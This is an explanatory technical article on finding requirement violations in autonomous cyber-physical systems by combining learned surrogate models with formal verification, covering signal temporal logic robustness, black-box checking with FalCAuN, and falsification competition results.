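# Generating Hard Test Scenarios for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning and Formal Verification

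## How learning and formal verification work together to find failures

A cyber-physical system is software that controls a physical machine, such as a car, aircraft, robot or pacemaker, through sensors and actuators. It is autonomous to the extent that the software chooses the machine's actions without human input. Before anyone relies on such a system, its engineers write down requirements (the aircraft must stay above the ground, the car must stay under a certain speed) and look for situations in which the system violates them. Researchers call this search falsification. A successful search ends with a counterexample, which is an input and the resulting behaviour that violates the requirement.

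Engineers rarely search for failures in the controller alone. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a rule against hitting pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as well as the car. The system under test therefore includes the controller, the machine it controls and their surroundings, usually in simulation. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to make the search more efficient by adding machine learning, which generalises from earlier runs, and formal verification, which analyses a model of a system mathematically.

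### Why driving and random simulation miss failures

In October 2025, for example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after one of its cars, with no safety operator aboard, passed a stopped school bus. That December, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars could stop or begin to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drive on before the bus had switched off the lights or pulled in the arm. NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

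Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, though a query is not a finding against the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing, NHTSA dated most of the incidents it had counted to after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update.

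The defect is a sequence of events in which the car stops, waits, and leaves too soon. A mileage total does not show how often that sequence occurred, or whether anyone checked the car's behaviour against the rule when it did. There are also a great many sequences to try. If the surroundings can do one of ten things each second, a 20-second scene can unfold in 10<sup>20</sup> ways. Corso and colleagues add that developers tend to run this kind of search on mature systems, which seldom fail, and that parts built by machine learning can fail in ways their designers did not foresee.

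Random simulation can miss failures even in a small test problem. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use a standard problem in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The tester sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, so each test is a list of ten numbers. With no braking, the car reaches 119.6 within the time limit if the throttle is full at the first three moments and zero afterwards, and 120.2, a violation, if the throttle is full throughout. Uniform random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each.

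Random sampling can easily miss a violation that requires several extreme inputs at once. If, hypothetically, a violation needed four throttle values in the top twentieth of their range and two brake values in the bottom twentieth, one random test in 64 million would qualify. Yet on the same car, with a limit on engine speed instead of road speed, random sampling found a violation every time and needed fewer than eight simulations on average. It is worth trying first because it takes almost no effort to set up, but failing to find a violation this way is weak evidence of safety.

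Each simulation can also be slow. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) worked with an industrial satellite model that took about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of flight. A search needing a thousand such runs would take about 58 days on one machine.

### Testing some behaviours, verifying all of them

Testing runs the real system or its simulator on chosen inputs, so it covers only some of the system's behaviours. Formal verification covers every behaviour of a model, but a model isn't always available. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) gives the example of a telephone switch. A buyer who wants to know whether call waiting works can test the switch but has no model of it to verify. Extracting a model from millions of lines of code is probably infeasible and could introduce errors.

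The form of verification they had in mind is model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether every behaviour of a model meets a requirement and returns a counterexample if one does not. When the model has finitely many states, the algorithm can follow every transition out of every state it reaches, looking for a route to a forbidden state, until there are no new states to explore.

Speed and position can take infinitely many values, so for continuous models engineers often use reachability analysis, which handles whole sets of states at once. The tool starts with the set of all permitted starting states, computes a set containing every state the model could be in a moment later under any permitted input, and repeats the step from there. If none of these sets touches the forbidden region, the model is safe for the period covered. For all but the simplest dynamics, however, no computable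 set fits the true states exactly, as Abate, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. Tools compute a set that is too large, by an amount that is hard to determine. An oversized set may overlap the forbidden region even though no trajectory of the model ever goes there, and in that case the analysis does not establish whether the model is safe.

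Many cyber-physical systems can be modeled as hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switches, such as a gear change. For many classes of hybrid systems, reachability is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model in the class and always finish. Roughly, this is because an exact real number can hold unlimited information, so a hybrid model can simulate any computer program. A method that could always determine which states such a model reaches could also determine whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

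Undecidability applies to whole classes of models, and tools do verify particular models within them. In practice, the computation required and the difficulty of translating models into logic stop people before undecidability does. Engineers commonly build their simulators in Simulink, a graphical modelling language, and Menghi and colleagues note that a Simulink model may contain arbitrary C code or a neural network. Someone has to translate such parts into logic case by case, sometimes with a loss of precision.

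### The loop

If the full system is too big to verify and too slow to test at length, a tester can learn a smaller model from a modest number of runs and verify that. The model will be wrong in places. The method depends on catching its errors by going back to the system under test, and it proceeds like this:

1. The tester runs the system under test on some inputs and records the outputs.
2. A learning algorithm builds a model that reproduces the recorded runs and extends them to inputs nobody has tried. This is a surrogate model, a cheaper model that the tester searches in place of the system.
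3. A verification tool looks for a behaviour of the model that violates the requirement.
4. If the tool finds one, the tester replays the same input on the system under test.
5. If the system violates the requirement too, the tester reports a counterexample. If it does not, the violation was a spurious counterexample, one that exists only in the learned model. The learning algorithm then uses the replayed run to correct the model, and the process returns to step 3.

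When the verification tool finds no violation in the model, the tester runs further tests to find any difference between the model and the system, a step called conformance testing. If the tester finds a difference, it returns it to the learning algorithm. If it finds none within the budget, the search ends without a counterexample.

Suppose, in an invented version of the school bus example, that a waiting car always moved off in the first runs when the vehicle in front did, and that the bus had always switched off its lights by then. From those runs, the algorithm builds a model in which the car follows the vehicle in front regardless of the lights. The model checker then returns a sequence in which the lights come on, the car stops, the vehicle in front leaves, and the car follows while the lights are still flashing. The team runs this sequence in the simulator, which is useful even if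 the model is wrong. If the simulated car drives off, they have found a real defect in the simulated system. If it stays put, the algorithm refines the model by splitting "waiting" into two states, one with the lights on and one with them off.

Verifying the early, crude models as well as the final one reduces the number of queries needed to find failures. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the algorithm could learn the complete model, checking every intermediate version found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final model.

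Tools differ most in the third step. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) introduced FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model and model checks it. FReaK fits a linear model and computes its reachable sets. ARIsTEO, which Menghi and colleagues built for the satellite problem, keeps the rest of the loop but only tests its surrogate, running many simulations that take little compute. Testing is a weaker analysis because it can miss a violation in the surrogate, but it places fewer demands on the surrogate's form.

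### Learning a model or learning what to try

In the loop above, learning produces a model of the system, but it can also propose tests directly, without such a model. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe CRLFal, a tool in which a reinforcement learning agent earns rewards for inputs that push the system towards a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues asked a large language model for the ten throttle and brake values, ran them, and put the result into the next prompt. On the speed limit problem, the first suggestion was a counterexample in all ten attempts, presumably because the language model already associates throttle with speed. On four of their 21 requirements, the method found no violation within its budget of 100 simulations.

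This kind of proposer provides no model to verify, so the only formal part is the requirement itself, typically a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on signals that change over time. A monitoring program uses the formula to compute each run's robustness, the margin by which the run met or broke the requirement. This is less than verification, but every proposal is run directly on the system under test, so a bad proposer wastes simulations without producing spurious counterexamples.

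Another advantage of a learned model is that it describes the system independently of any one requirement. Waga checks one model against many requirements, so system runs made for the first also help with the rest. An agent trained on the reward for one requirement does not produce a description that can be reused for others.

### Where the methods came from

The idea that testing resembles learning predates the loop. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in their review *Beyond Pass/Fail*, trace it to work by Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin in 1982 and by Elaine Weyuker in 1983. Budd and Angluin proposed that a set of tests is adequate when the model inferred from it is equivalent to the program. In 1999, Peled and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure by combining one of Angluin's learning algorithms with model checking and conformance testing. They called it black-box checking because the tester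 sees only inputs and outputs.

Their method assumed a finite set of inputs and a finite number of states. Control engineers work with real-valued signals, so they instead gave each run a robustness score. Corso and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas and a 2010 paper by Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler for how to calculate it. Falsification then means minimising this score, which the tools Breach and S-TaLiRo soon did with general-purpose optimisers.

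FalCAuN combined the two lines of work in 2020. When it finds no violation in its learned model, it searches for differences between the model and the system, guiding the search towards low robustness, where an undiscovered failure is more likely. Falsification tools of all these kinds are now compared in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition founded in 2017, and eight of them entered in 2026.

### What a counterexample proves and a clean result does not

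Replaying a counterexample in the simulator proves that the simulated system breaks the requirement, even if the learned model was poor or the input was a lucky guess. Anyone with the simulator can repeat the run. The competition relies on this repeatability. Entrants submit the inputs they found, and in 2026 Khandait analysed those inputs to confirm that they broke the requirements. The organisers have no comparable check for claims of safety. Abate and colleagues report that ARCH-COMP has so far not used certificates of safety, since checking one can be as hard as checking the original property.

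Even a counterexample only shows a failure in the simulator, which may differ from the real vehicle. A finite run can also violate only some requirements. For example, it cannot violate "the car eventually reaches its destination", which sets no deadline, because the car might still arrive after the run ends.

Finding no failures in a learned model does not prove that the system is safe without further assumptions, because the model is built from a finite number of runs and may lack the behaviour that leads to a failure. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older technique that inspired Menghi and colleagues, also replays counterexamples and refines the model, but it starts from a known design. The engineer simplifies that design in a way that keeps all of its behaviours and may add others, so if the simplified model is safe, the design is safe too.

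Peled and colleagues described a machine that works like a combination lock. One correct input moves it a step closer to failure, and any other sends it back to the start. With ten possible inputs and a failure six steps deep, only one six-input sequence in a million causes the failure, and a model learned from all the others would look safe. They regarded such machines as pathological and showed that errors in most machines are far easier to find, but a tester facing an unknown system cannot tell which kind it is. An upper bound on the number of states would let the tester find out, given enough tests. Pellen and colleagues consider that assumption typically unrealistic and treat the loop of learning and verification as a way to find bugs quickly.

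## Writing the requirement and choosing the inputs to search

Before a search begins, someone has to decide what counts as a violation and which inputs the search may try. If the requirement is poorly written, the search may report failures that don't matter or find none. No search can find a failure that the permitted inputs cannot cause.

Most requirements start out too vague to test. *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, 2022), a doctoral thesis that draws on models from Volvo Cars, uses an invented example because real industrial requirements are confidential. The example begins as "the car should be comfortable to drive." Part of comfort is that the car responds quickly to the accelerator, which the thesis refines into a numerical rule. If the pedal angle is at least 70 degrees and the speed is at most 200 km/h, the car must shift gear correctly within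 0.5 seconds, and the driver must feel full acceleration within another two seconds. An engineer then knows which signals to record and when the rule applies.

### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic (STL) turns such a rule into a formula. It starts from comparisons like "speed ≤ 120" and combines them with "not", "and", "or" and operators about time. The robustness of the whole formula, written ρ, follows from the robustness of its parts:

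| Formula | Holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | speed is at most 120 now | 120 − speed |
| not A | A fails | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A, from time a to b | A holds at every moment in the window | the smallest ρ(A) in the window |
| eventually A, from time a to b | A holds at some moment in the window | the largest ρ(A) in the window |

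"A implies B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). STL also has an "until" operator, for a condition that must hold until another becomes true.

AT1, the speed limit problem from the falsification competition, is "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120". The margin at each moment is 120 minus the speed, and "always" means taking the smallest margin, so the robustness is 120 minus the peak speed in that time. The two runs from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues described earlier, with peaks of 119.6 and 120.2, score about +0.4 and −0.2. The first car also exceeds 120, but just after the 20 seconds end, so it doesn't violate AT1.

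For an "eventually" requirement, robustness depends on the best moment instead of the worst. In Lidén Eddeland's example, the engine of the same simulated car must reach 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) within 20 seconds. Three test inputs produce peaks of 3,718, 3,264 and 1,896 rpm, so their robustness values are about 1,718, 1,264 and −104.

The operators can also nest. Another competition requirement applies to a line of cars. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds. To score a run, the monitor finds the largest gap in each 30-second stretch, takes the smallest of those, and subtracts 15.

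A positive robustness score guarantees that the run meets the requirement and a negative one that it violates it, but a run that scores zero may do either. For example, Khandait and colleagues write AT1 with the speed strictly below 120, so a car that peaks at exactly 120 violates their version but satisfies the version that allows 120, with a robustness of 0 in both.

The score also leaves out much of what happened. A car that reaches 119 once and a car that holds 119 for ten seconds both get +1 on AT1. Standard robustness measures distance in the signal's value, so it does not show how long after a deadline an event occurred. Other versions measure time instead.

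### From ten numbers to a drive

An optimiser can't choose a separate throttle value for every instant of a 50-second drive, so testers let it choose values at a few control points and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. For AT1, the seven throttle points come every 8.3 seconds and the three brake points at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, with a smooth curve between neighbouring points. The throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325. Each test is therefore a point in a ten-dimensional box, and falsifying AT1 means finding a point where the robustness is negative.

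The rule for filling in values between control points matters as much as the values themselves. In the run that peaked at 119.6, the throttle was full at 0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds and zero from 25 seconds on. The curve between the third and fourth points lowered the throttle to about 65 by second 20, which kept the car under the limit. If the tester had instead held each value until the next control point, the throttle would have stayed full until second 25. Up to second 20, that run would have been identical to the one that reached 120.2, so it would have been a counterexample.

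Spacing limits which inputs the search can try. With brake points 25 seconds apart, no input contains a two-second press of the brake, so the search cannot find a failure that needs one. The input format can also matter a lot, as the competition shows. Entrants design their own signals in one format, while the other prescribes constant values that jump at most once every five seconds. Under requirement AT51, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. In the free format, uniform random sampling violated AT51 in only one run out of ten, after 923 simulations. In the prescribed format it did so in all ten runs, after about 20 simulations on average, presumably because sudden pedal changes provoke quick gear changes. For the same rule about second gear, the free format needed an average of 4 simulations and the prescribed format 74, so neither format is better in general.

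Adding control points also makes the search harder, since each one adds a dimension. Some of them cannot affect the result. AT1 concerns only the first 20 seconds, so the last two throttle values, at about 42 and 50 seconds, have no influence on it, but the optimiser still has to choose them. Lidén Eddeland concludes that choosing the parameters takes expert knowledge of the system and has no general solution. Starting with few points is reasonable. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, a 2018 paper on a search that refines its inputs as it goes, builds on the observation that coarse signals typically either cause a violation immediately or need only small changes to do so.

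The ends of the ranges need particular care because failures often occur there. The AT1 counterexample has every throttle value at its maximum and every brake value at its minimum, and it exceeds the limit by only 0.2. A search that capped the throttle at 95 would very probably miss it. Lidén Eddeland found that many public benchmark problems have failures at such corners of the input space, and proposes testing corners alongside random points as the baseline for judging optimisers.

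Some problems have no input signal to vary. In the competition's F-16 problem, an automatic system must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 seconds, and the search chooses only the starting roll, pitch and yaw. The permitted pitch runs from −72 to −63 degrees, a steep dive, so a search that found no crash would provide no evidence about shallower dives.

### When one signal hides another

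AT1 involves a single signal, but problems arise when a formula compares signals measured in different units. AT6a requires that if engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, road speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, a test must keep engine speed below 3,000 rpm for all 30 seconds and still get the car to 35 within the first 4.

Suppose a run has a peak engine speed of 3,400 rpm and a peak road speed of 30 in the first four seconds. The "if" part fails by 400, which satisfies the requirement, and the "then" part holds by 5. The robustness is max(400, 5) = 400. If the car had reached 34, 1 short of the limit, the robustness would still be 400. The score gives the optimiser no information about road speed until the engine's peak is within a few rpm of 3,000. Until then, the obvious way to lower the score is to ease off the throttle, which also makes the car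 slower to reach 35.

In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem. They note that it depends on the arbitrary choice of unit. If engine speed were measured in revolutions per hour, the same run would score 24,000. Replacing the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition does not solve the problem.

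*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests dividing each signal by its operating range, noting that a score that mixes units has no direct physical meaning anyway. This only partly solves the problem. If engine speed ranged over 5,000 rpm and road speed over 160, the two margins would become 0.08 and about 0.03. Engine speed would still determine the score, though road speed would start to count when engine speed was about 156 rpm above its limit instead of 5. Rescaling can also change which of two runs ranks as closer to failure, as *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) warns about its own scaled score.

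Zhang and colleagues avoid the comparison. Their algorithm picks one part of the formula, tries to lower its robustness for a while, and then favours whichever part has made more progress relative to its own past values. Changing the units made almost no difference on their benchmarks. The method handles only requirements with a single "always" around two parts joined by "and" or "or".

ForeSee, a competition tool, extends the idea to more deeply nested formulas. Wherever the formula joins parts with "and" or "or", ForeSee selects one part to score numerically and evaluates the others only as true or false. Suppose it selects the road-speed part of AT6a. Any run in which the engine passes 3,000 rpm satisfies the requirement, so it gets an infinite score. Among the other runs, a peak road speed of 30 scores 5 and a peak of 34 scores 1, so the optimiser can now distinguish them. If ForeSee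 selects the engine part instead, it compares only runs in which the car reached 35 in time. A tree search tries different selections and spends more simulations on those where the score is falling.

The drawback is that runs with an infinite score do not guide the search. While the road-speed part is selected, an engine peak of 3,010 scores no better than one of 3,400. The gain on AT6a in the 2026 competition was modest. ForeSee needed 108 simulations on average, compared with 157 for random sampling in the prescribed format.

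### Requirements that test nothing, or the wrong thing

According to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that countermeasure must follow". If the trigger never occurs during a run, the requirement holds vacuously, so even many such runs don't test the countermeasure.

The choice of inputs can cause this without anyone noticing. One of the competition's fuel-control requirements applies only when the throttle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40 degrees, or back, within 0.05 seconds. The error in the air–fuel mixture must then stay under 0.008 from one to five seconds after the jump. The competition holds the throttle constant for five seconds at a time, so it can jump between segments. If a tester joined the same values with straight lines, the throttle could move by at most about 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds, and every run would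 pass without testing the controller's response. To guard against this, a tester can first try to falsify "the trigger never occurs" and move on to the full requirement only if the search succeeds.

A missing precondition causes the opposite problem: the search can return a counterexample that isn't a defect. In the run where the engine failed to reach 2,000 rpm, the throttle was at zero for the first three control points and the brake started at 500. An engine that stays slow while the driver brakes is working properly. The requirement should have applied only when the driver asks for power. "Never crash" has the same problem, since another driver can always ram a parked car. A Toyota Research Institute of North America presentation notes that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement without an answer to "unless what?"

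Thresholds need a reason too, because the result can depend on them. In one competition problem, the position of a levitating magnet must settle within a tolerance of 0.005 plus 3% of the target position. Random sampling found violations in all ten runs. With 4% instead of 3%, it found none, although FReaK, which searches a learned model, still found violations in every run. For a target of 2, this change raises the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085. Finding a violation, or failing to find one, means little unless someone can explain why 0.085 is acceptable and 0.09 is not.

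Input ranges can be too narrow or too wide. If a test generator always has the school bus switch off its lights before the traffic moves, it cannot reproduce the defect Waymo reported. A generator that draws a new random pedal value at every time step will have the driver press the accelerator tens of times a second, which nobody can do. Lidén Eddeland suggests generating smooth curves, or simplifying a failing input while it still fails, which may leave a plausible one. Even two groups working on the same simulated car may disagree about what is possible. The brake value of 500 in Lidén Eddeland's counterexample is well above the competition's limit of 325. The competition also allows full throttle and full brake at once.

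Requirements on perception are harder to write. STL compares numbers, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is positive exactly when the image contains a pedestrian. In simulation, a tester can compare the detector's output with the pedestrians' true positions, but must then decide which misses are acceptable, based on how far away the pedestrian is, how well hidden, and for how many frames the detector misses them. *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) instead puts the requirement on the robot's task and treats perception errors as random noise with an assumed bell-shaped distribution, or a mixture of several. This avoids defining "pedestrian", but the result is only as accurate as the noise model. A model that draws each error independently will badly underestimate how often a detector misses the same person for two seconds in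 a row.

### When ranges are not enough

A plain search for counterexamples needs no probabilities, because any violation within the permitted ranges counts, even if it would never happen in real operation. Corso and colleagues distinguish this task from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Those two tasks require a nominal distribution, which is the assumed probability of each scenario in real operation. Testers usually build this distribution from real-world data or expert judgement, according to the 2024 paper *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

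A distribution is also necessary when an input, such as sensor noise, has no natural limits. If the range is wide enough, some sequence of errors will make almost any controller crash, so finding one shows nothing useful.

Sampling uniformly within the ranges does not show how likely a driver is to meet a fault. Part-X, a method that estimates what share of the search box leads to violations, put that share for AT51 between 22% and 59% in the prescribed input format and at zero in the free one, although the car and the rule were the same. Neither figure is the probability that a driver will meet the fault. Estimating that probability requires a distribution over whole input sequences, not just single values, because a driver who is accelerating now will probably still be accelerating a moment later. The tester should write down this distribution before seeing any failures, to avoid the temptation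 to call an awkward one improbable.

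## Learning a finite-state model and model checking it

A tester can begin the search once they have a requirement and a set of permitted inputs. Black-box checking, a loop that Peled and colleagues proposed in 1999, learns a finite-state model so that a model checker can examine everything the model can do. Some researchers call it learning-based testing.

The model is usually a Mealy machine. It has finitely many states and input symbols, and each combination of state and symbol determines one output and one next state. The same sequence of inputs therefore always produces the same sequence of outputs.

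### Working out states from the outside

The learning algorithm, or learner, infers the system's internal states from its behaviour because it cannot see them directly. Suppose the tester runs two input sequences and then applies the same further inputs after each. If the outputs from those further inputs differ, the two sequences must have led to different states. If the outputs match for every possible continuation, the learner can treat the two states as the same. Dana Angluin built the L* algorithm on this idea in 1987, and most later learners refine it.

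A learner of this kind uses two kinds of query. A membership query is a request for the system's output on a particular input sequence, which the tester gets by resetting the system and running the sequence. (The name comes from Angluin's original task, in which the answer was whether a string belonged to a language.) An equivalence query is a request to check whether the current model, called the hypothesis, is correct. Nobody can check this directly for a black box, so testers use conformance testing as a substitute.

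For each known state, the learner stores one input sequence that reaches it and the continuations that distinguish it from the other states. It then tries every input symbol from every known state and applies those continuations to identify the resulting state. If the result matches a known state, the learner adds a transition to that state. Otherwise, it adds a new state and tries every symbol from there as well. Once every state has a transition for every symbol, the hypothesis is ready for the model checker.

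### A false alarm, then a real failure

In an invented example, a car's sensor reports "obstacle" or "clear" once a second, and the car either drives or brakes. The requirement is that whenever the sensor reports three obstacles within five seconds, the car brakes at least once between the first report and the third, inclusive. The software, which the tester cannot read, brakes on the second of two obstacle reports in a row and then resets its count.

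A learner that uses few tests starts with two one-second runs, one with the input "obstacle" and one with "clear", and the car drives in both. Nothing so far distinguishes one situation from another, so the first hypothesis has a single state in which the car always drives. The model checker returns the shortest violation, three obstacles in a row. When the tester replays it, the car's actual outputs are drive, brake, drive. The car braked in time, so the counterexample was spurious.

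The replay still taught the learner something. At the start an obstacle leaves the car driving, but after one obstacle a second makes it brake. These must be two states, and "one more obstacle" is the test that separates them. The learner uses that test to place the remaining arrows. It needs two new runs, "clear, obstacle" and "obstacle, clear, obstacle", and the car drives throughout both. A clear report therefore leads to the first state from either state. The replayed run had already shown that braking does too. The second hypothesis looks like this:

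| State | Input "obstacle" | Input "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen | drive, go to "One seen" | drive, stay |
| One seen | brake, go to "Nothing seen" | drive, go to "Nothing seen" |

The model checker now returns "obstacle, clear, obstacle, clear, obstacle", with the car driving throughout. On replay, the real car also keeps driving. This is a genuine defect, since a detection that flickers on and off never makes the car brake. It took six runs to find, and none of the first five lasted more than three seconds. The model checker constructed the failure from steps that the learner had only recorded separately.

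A learned model is useful for checking requirements about order and timing, because a violation may combine steps that no single run contained. It is not needed for requirements that simply forbid some output, because every output in a learned Mealy machine comes from an actual run, so the violation would already have appeared during learning. Pellen and colleagues added a monitor that checked every learning run against the requirement as it happened, and this reduced the number of queries needed to find bugs by only about 5%.

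If the requirement had covered only three obstacle reports in a row, the two-state model would have passed. Conformance testing would come next, and any mismatch it found would go back to the learner, even if the mismatch did not violate the requirement. If the software also had a bug that made it ignore obstacles after its tenth stop, only a test long enough to include ten stops would reveal it, and the tester cannot know how long the test must be without an upper limit on the number of states.

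### Turning a car into symbols

A real car has no finite list of inputs, so users of FalCAuN, an open-source toolkit for systems written in Java or Simulink, have to choose one. For the automatic transmission in the 2026 falsification competition, FalCAuN's settings allowed a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 and a brake of 0 or 325, chosen every two seconds and interpolated linearly in between. Each of the six combinations of throttle and brake is one input symbol. AT1, the speed limit problem, lasts 20 seconds, or ten steps, so there are 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, input sequences.

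The outputs need the same treatment, so FalCAuN divides each output signal's range at the constants in the requirement. AT1 needs only two bands, speeds below 120 and speeds of 120 or more. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) uses a requirement that speed either stays under 100 for the first 26 seconds or is above 75 at second 28. This requires three bands: up to 75, between 75 and 100, and 100 or more.

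To check all 60 million sequences without trying each one, the model checker first turns the requirement into a second small machine that tracks how close a run is to a violation. For AT1, this tracker only has to count steps and detect a speed of 120 or more. The checker then explores pairs made up of a model state and a tracker state. Input sequences that reach the same pair have the same possible continuations, so the checker explores each pair only once. When no new pairs remain, it has covered every sequence.

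For example, if the learned model had 500 states, the checker would follow at most 30,000 transitions over ten steps with six symbols, without running a simulation. The reduction grows with the length of the run. In Waga's 2020 experiments, each input had 30 steps and four possible symbols at each step, which allows about 10<sup>18</sup> sequences. The models his main method learned for a set of speed limits averaged about 440 states, and therefore fewer than 1,800 transitions.

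In the 2026 competition, FalCAuN falsified AT1 in all ten runs, after 448 simulations on average, while random sampling never falsified it. The ten successes should probably count as one, because Khandait and colleagues report a mean equal to the median for every requirement FalCAuN falsified, which suggests that the runs were identical. Learning can also take more simulations than random sampling on easy problems. On AT2, the limit on engine speed, FalCAuN needed 128 simulations and random sampling fewer than eight.

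### Looking for differences where failures are likely

Conformance testing takes most of the time. Model checking a small finite-state model is quick, but each time the model passes, the tester has to run many simulations to look for an error in it. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), which describes the learning library that FalCAuN uses, also identifies the speed of the system under test as a typical bottleneck.

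Random conformance tests find differences between the system and the model, but many of these have nothing to do with the requirement. Waga's improvement uses the fact that, if the model satisfies the requirement, any input that makes the system violate it is also an input on which the two differ. Tests that bring the system close to a violation are therefore a good place to look for differences relevant to the requirement.

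FalCAuN searches for such tests with a genetic algorithm. It simulates a population of 150 input sequences, favours those with the lowest robustness as parents, combines pairs of parents, and occasionally changes a symbol at random. As soon as the system and the model disagree on a sequence, FalCAuN passes it to the learner and returns to model checking. Robustness only guides the search, because a sequence can expose a disagreement without violating any specification.

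Waga tested this in 2020 on the same simulated transmission, with the throttle either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325. Waga compared it with the optimiser-based tool Breach and with black-box checking that used random conformance tests. Each set of requirements contained several versions of one requirement with different thresholds, and each method attempted each set ten times. The table gives the average number of versions violated.

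| Requirement (number of versions) | Breach | Random tests | Robustness-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays under a limit (9) | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Speed is above a minimum in third gear (5) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Speed stays under a limit for 26 s, or is above a minimum at 28 s (9) | 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Engine speed is under a limit, or above a minimum one step later (6) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
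| A gear stays engaged for a set time after a shift (12) | 9.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Black-box checking did best on requirements about gears and sudden changes. The score for the third-gear requirement barely changes while the car is in any other gear, and Breach's optimiser tends to stop when the score is flat, whereas learning a model doesn't depend on the score changing. Robustness guidance contributed less than the main comparison suggests, since random conformance tests did as well on three of these five sets and nearly as well on a fourth. Guidance mostly made the method more reliable. On two other sets, of 8 and 12 versions, the guided method found every violation in about four minutes, while random testing found an average of 7.2 and 10.8 violations and took hours on average because a few attempts went badly.

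The comparison wasn't entirely even. FalCAuN had four hours for a whole set, while Breach had 15 minutes for each version. Breach also had a much larger space to search because it could choose any pedal value, whereas FalCAuN chose only extremes, where this benchmark's failures tend to lie. On the plain speed limits, Breach found as many violations as FalCAuN, in 12 minutes rather than FalCAuN's 69.

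### One model, many requirements

Reusing the model gave a clearer advantage. Waga varied the thresholds in one requirement, that a car below a certain speed must stay below a higher one for the next several seconds. With two versions, FalCAuN and Breach each took a little over three minutes. With 36 versions, both tools found violations of 31, but FalCAuN took about 8 minutes while Breach, which starts over for each version, took about 36 minutes.

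This works less well when the requirements are of a different kind. Waga checked the ten models learned from those 36 versions against four requirements they had not been built for. For "speed stays below 90", all ten models predicted a violation, and five of the predictions were right. For the other three, which combined a speed limit with a minimum speed at second 28, the models produced 24 counterexamples, all of them spurious. The replayed runs came close, missing a violation by about three or four units of speed on average. An old model can save a tester the early rounds of learning, but the tester still has to replay its counterexamples.

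Shijubo and colleagues found a way to avoid some conformance tests. When the model satisfies the requirement, their tool first checks it against stricter versions. Suppose the model keeps the speed under 120 for the required 20 seconds. The tool might then check the model against a 26-second version, and the model checker might return an input that makes the model violate it. The tester runs that input once on the simulated car. If the car satisfies the stricter version, the model is wrong, and one simulation has revealed the error. If the car violates it too, the run has revealed no difference, so the tool drops that version and tries another. Violating a stricter version does not count as a failure, because it is not the actual requirement.

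The tool generates the stricter versions mechanically, by replacing "or" with "and", turning "eventually" into "always", lengthening the period over which something must always hold, or shortening the period in which something must eventually happen. In 50 runs on each of five requirements for the transmission, its average time was between 5% and 66% lower than FalCAuN's. The largest gain came on a requirement about low gears, where the average number of simulations fell from about 2,300 to 960. On the hardest requirement, the number of runs that hit the four-hour limit fell from 13 to 5, but the average was still about 19,000 simulations. Running this many simulations is practical only because the transmission model, unlike the satellite model described earlier, runs in a fraction of a second.

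### How much early checking saves

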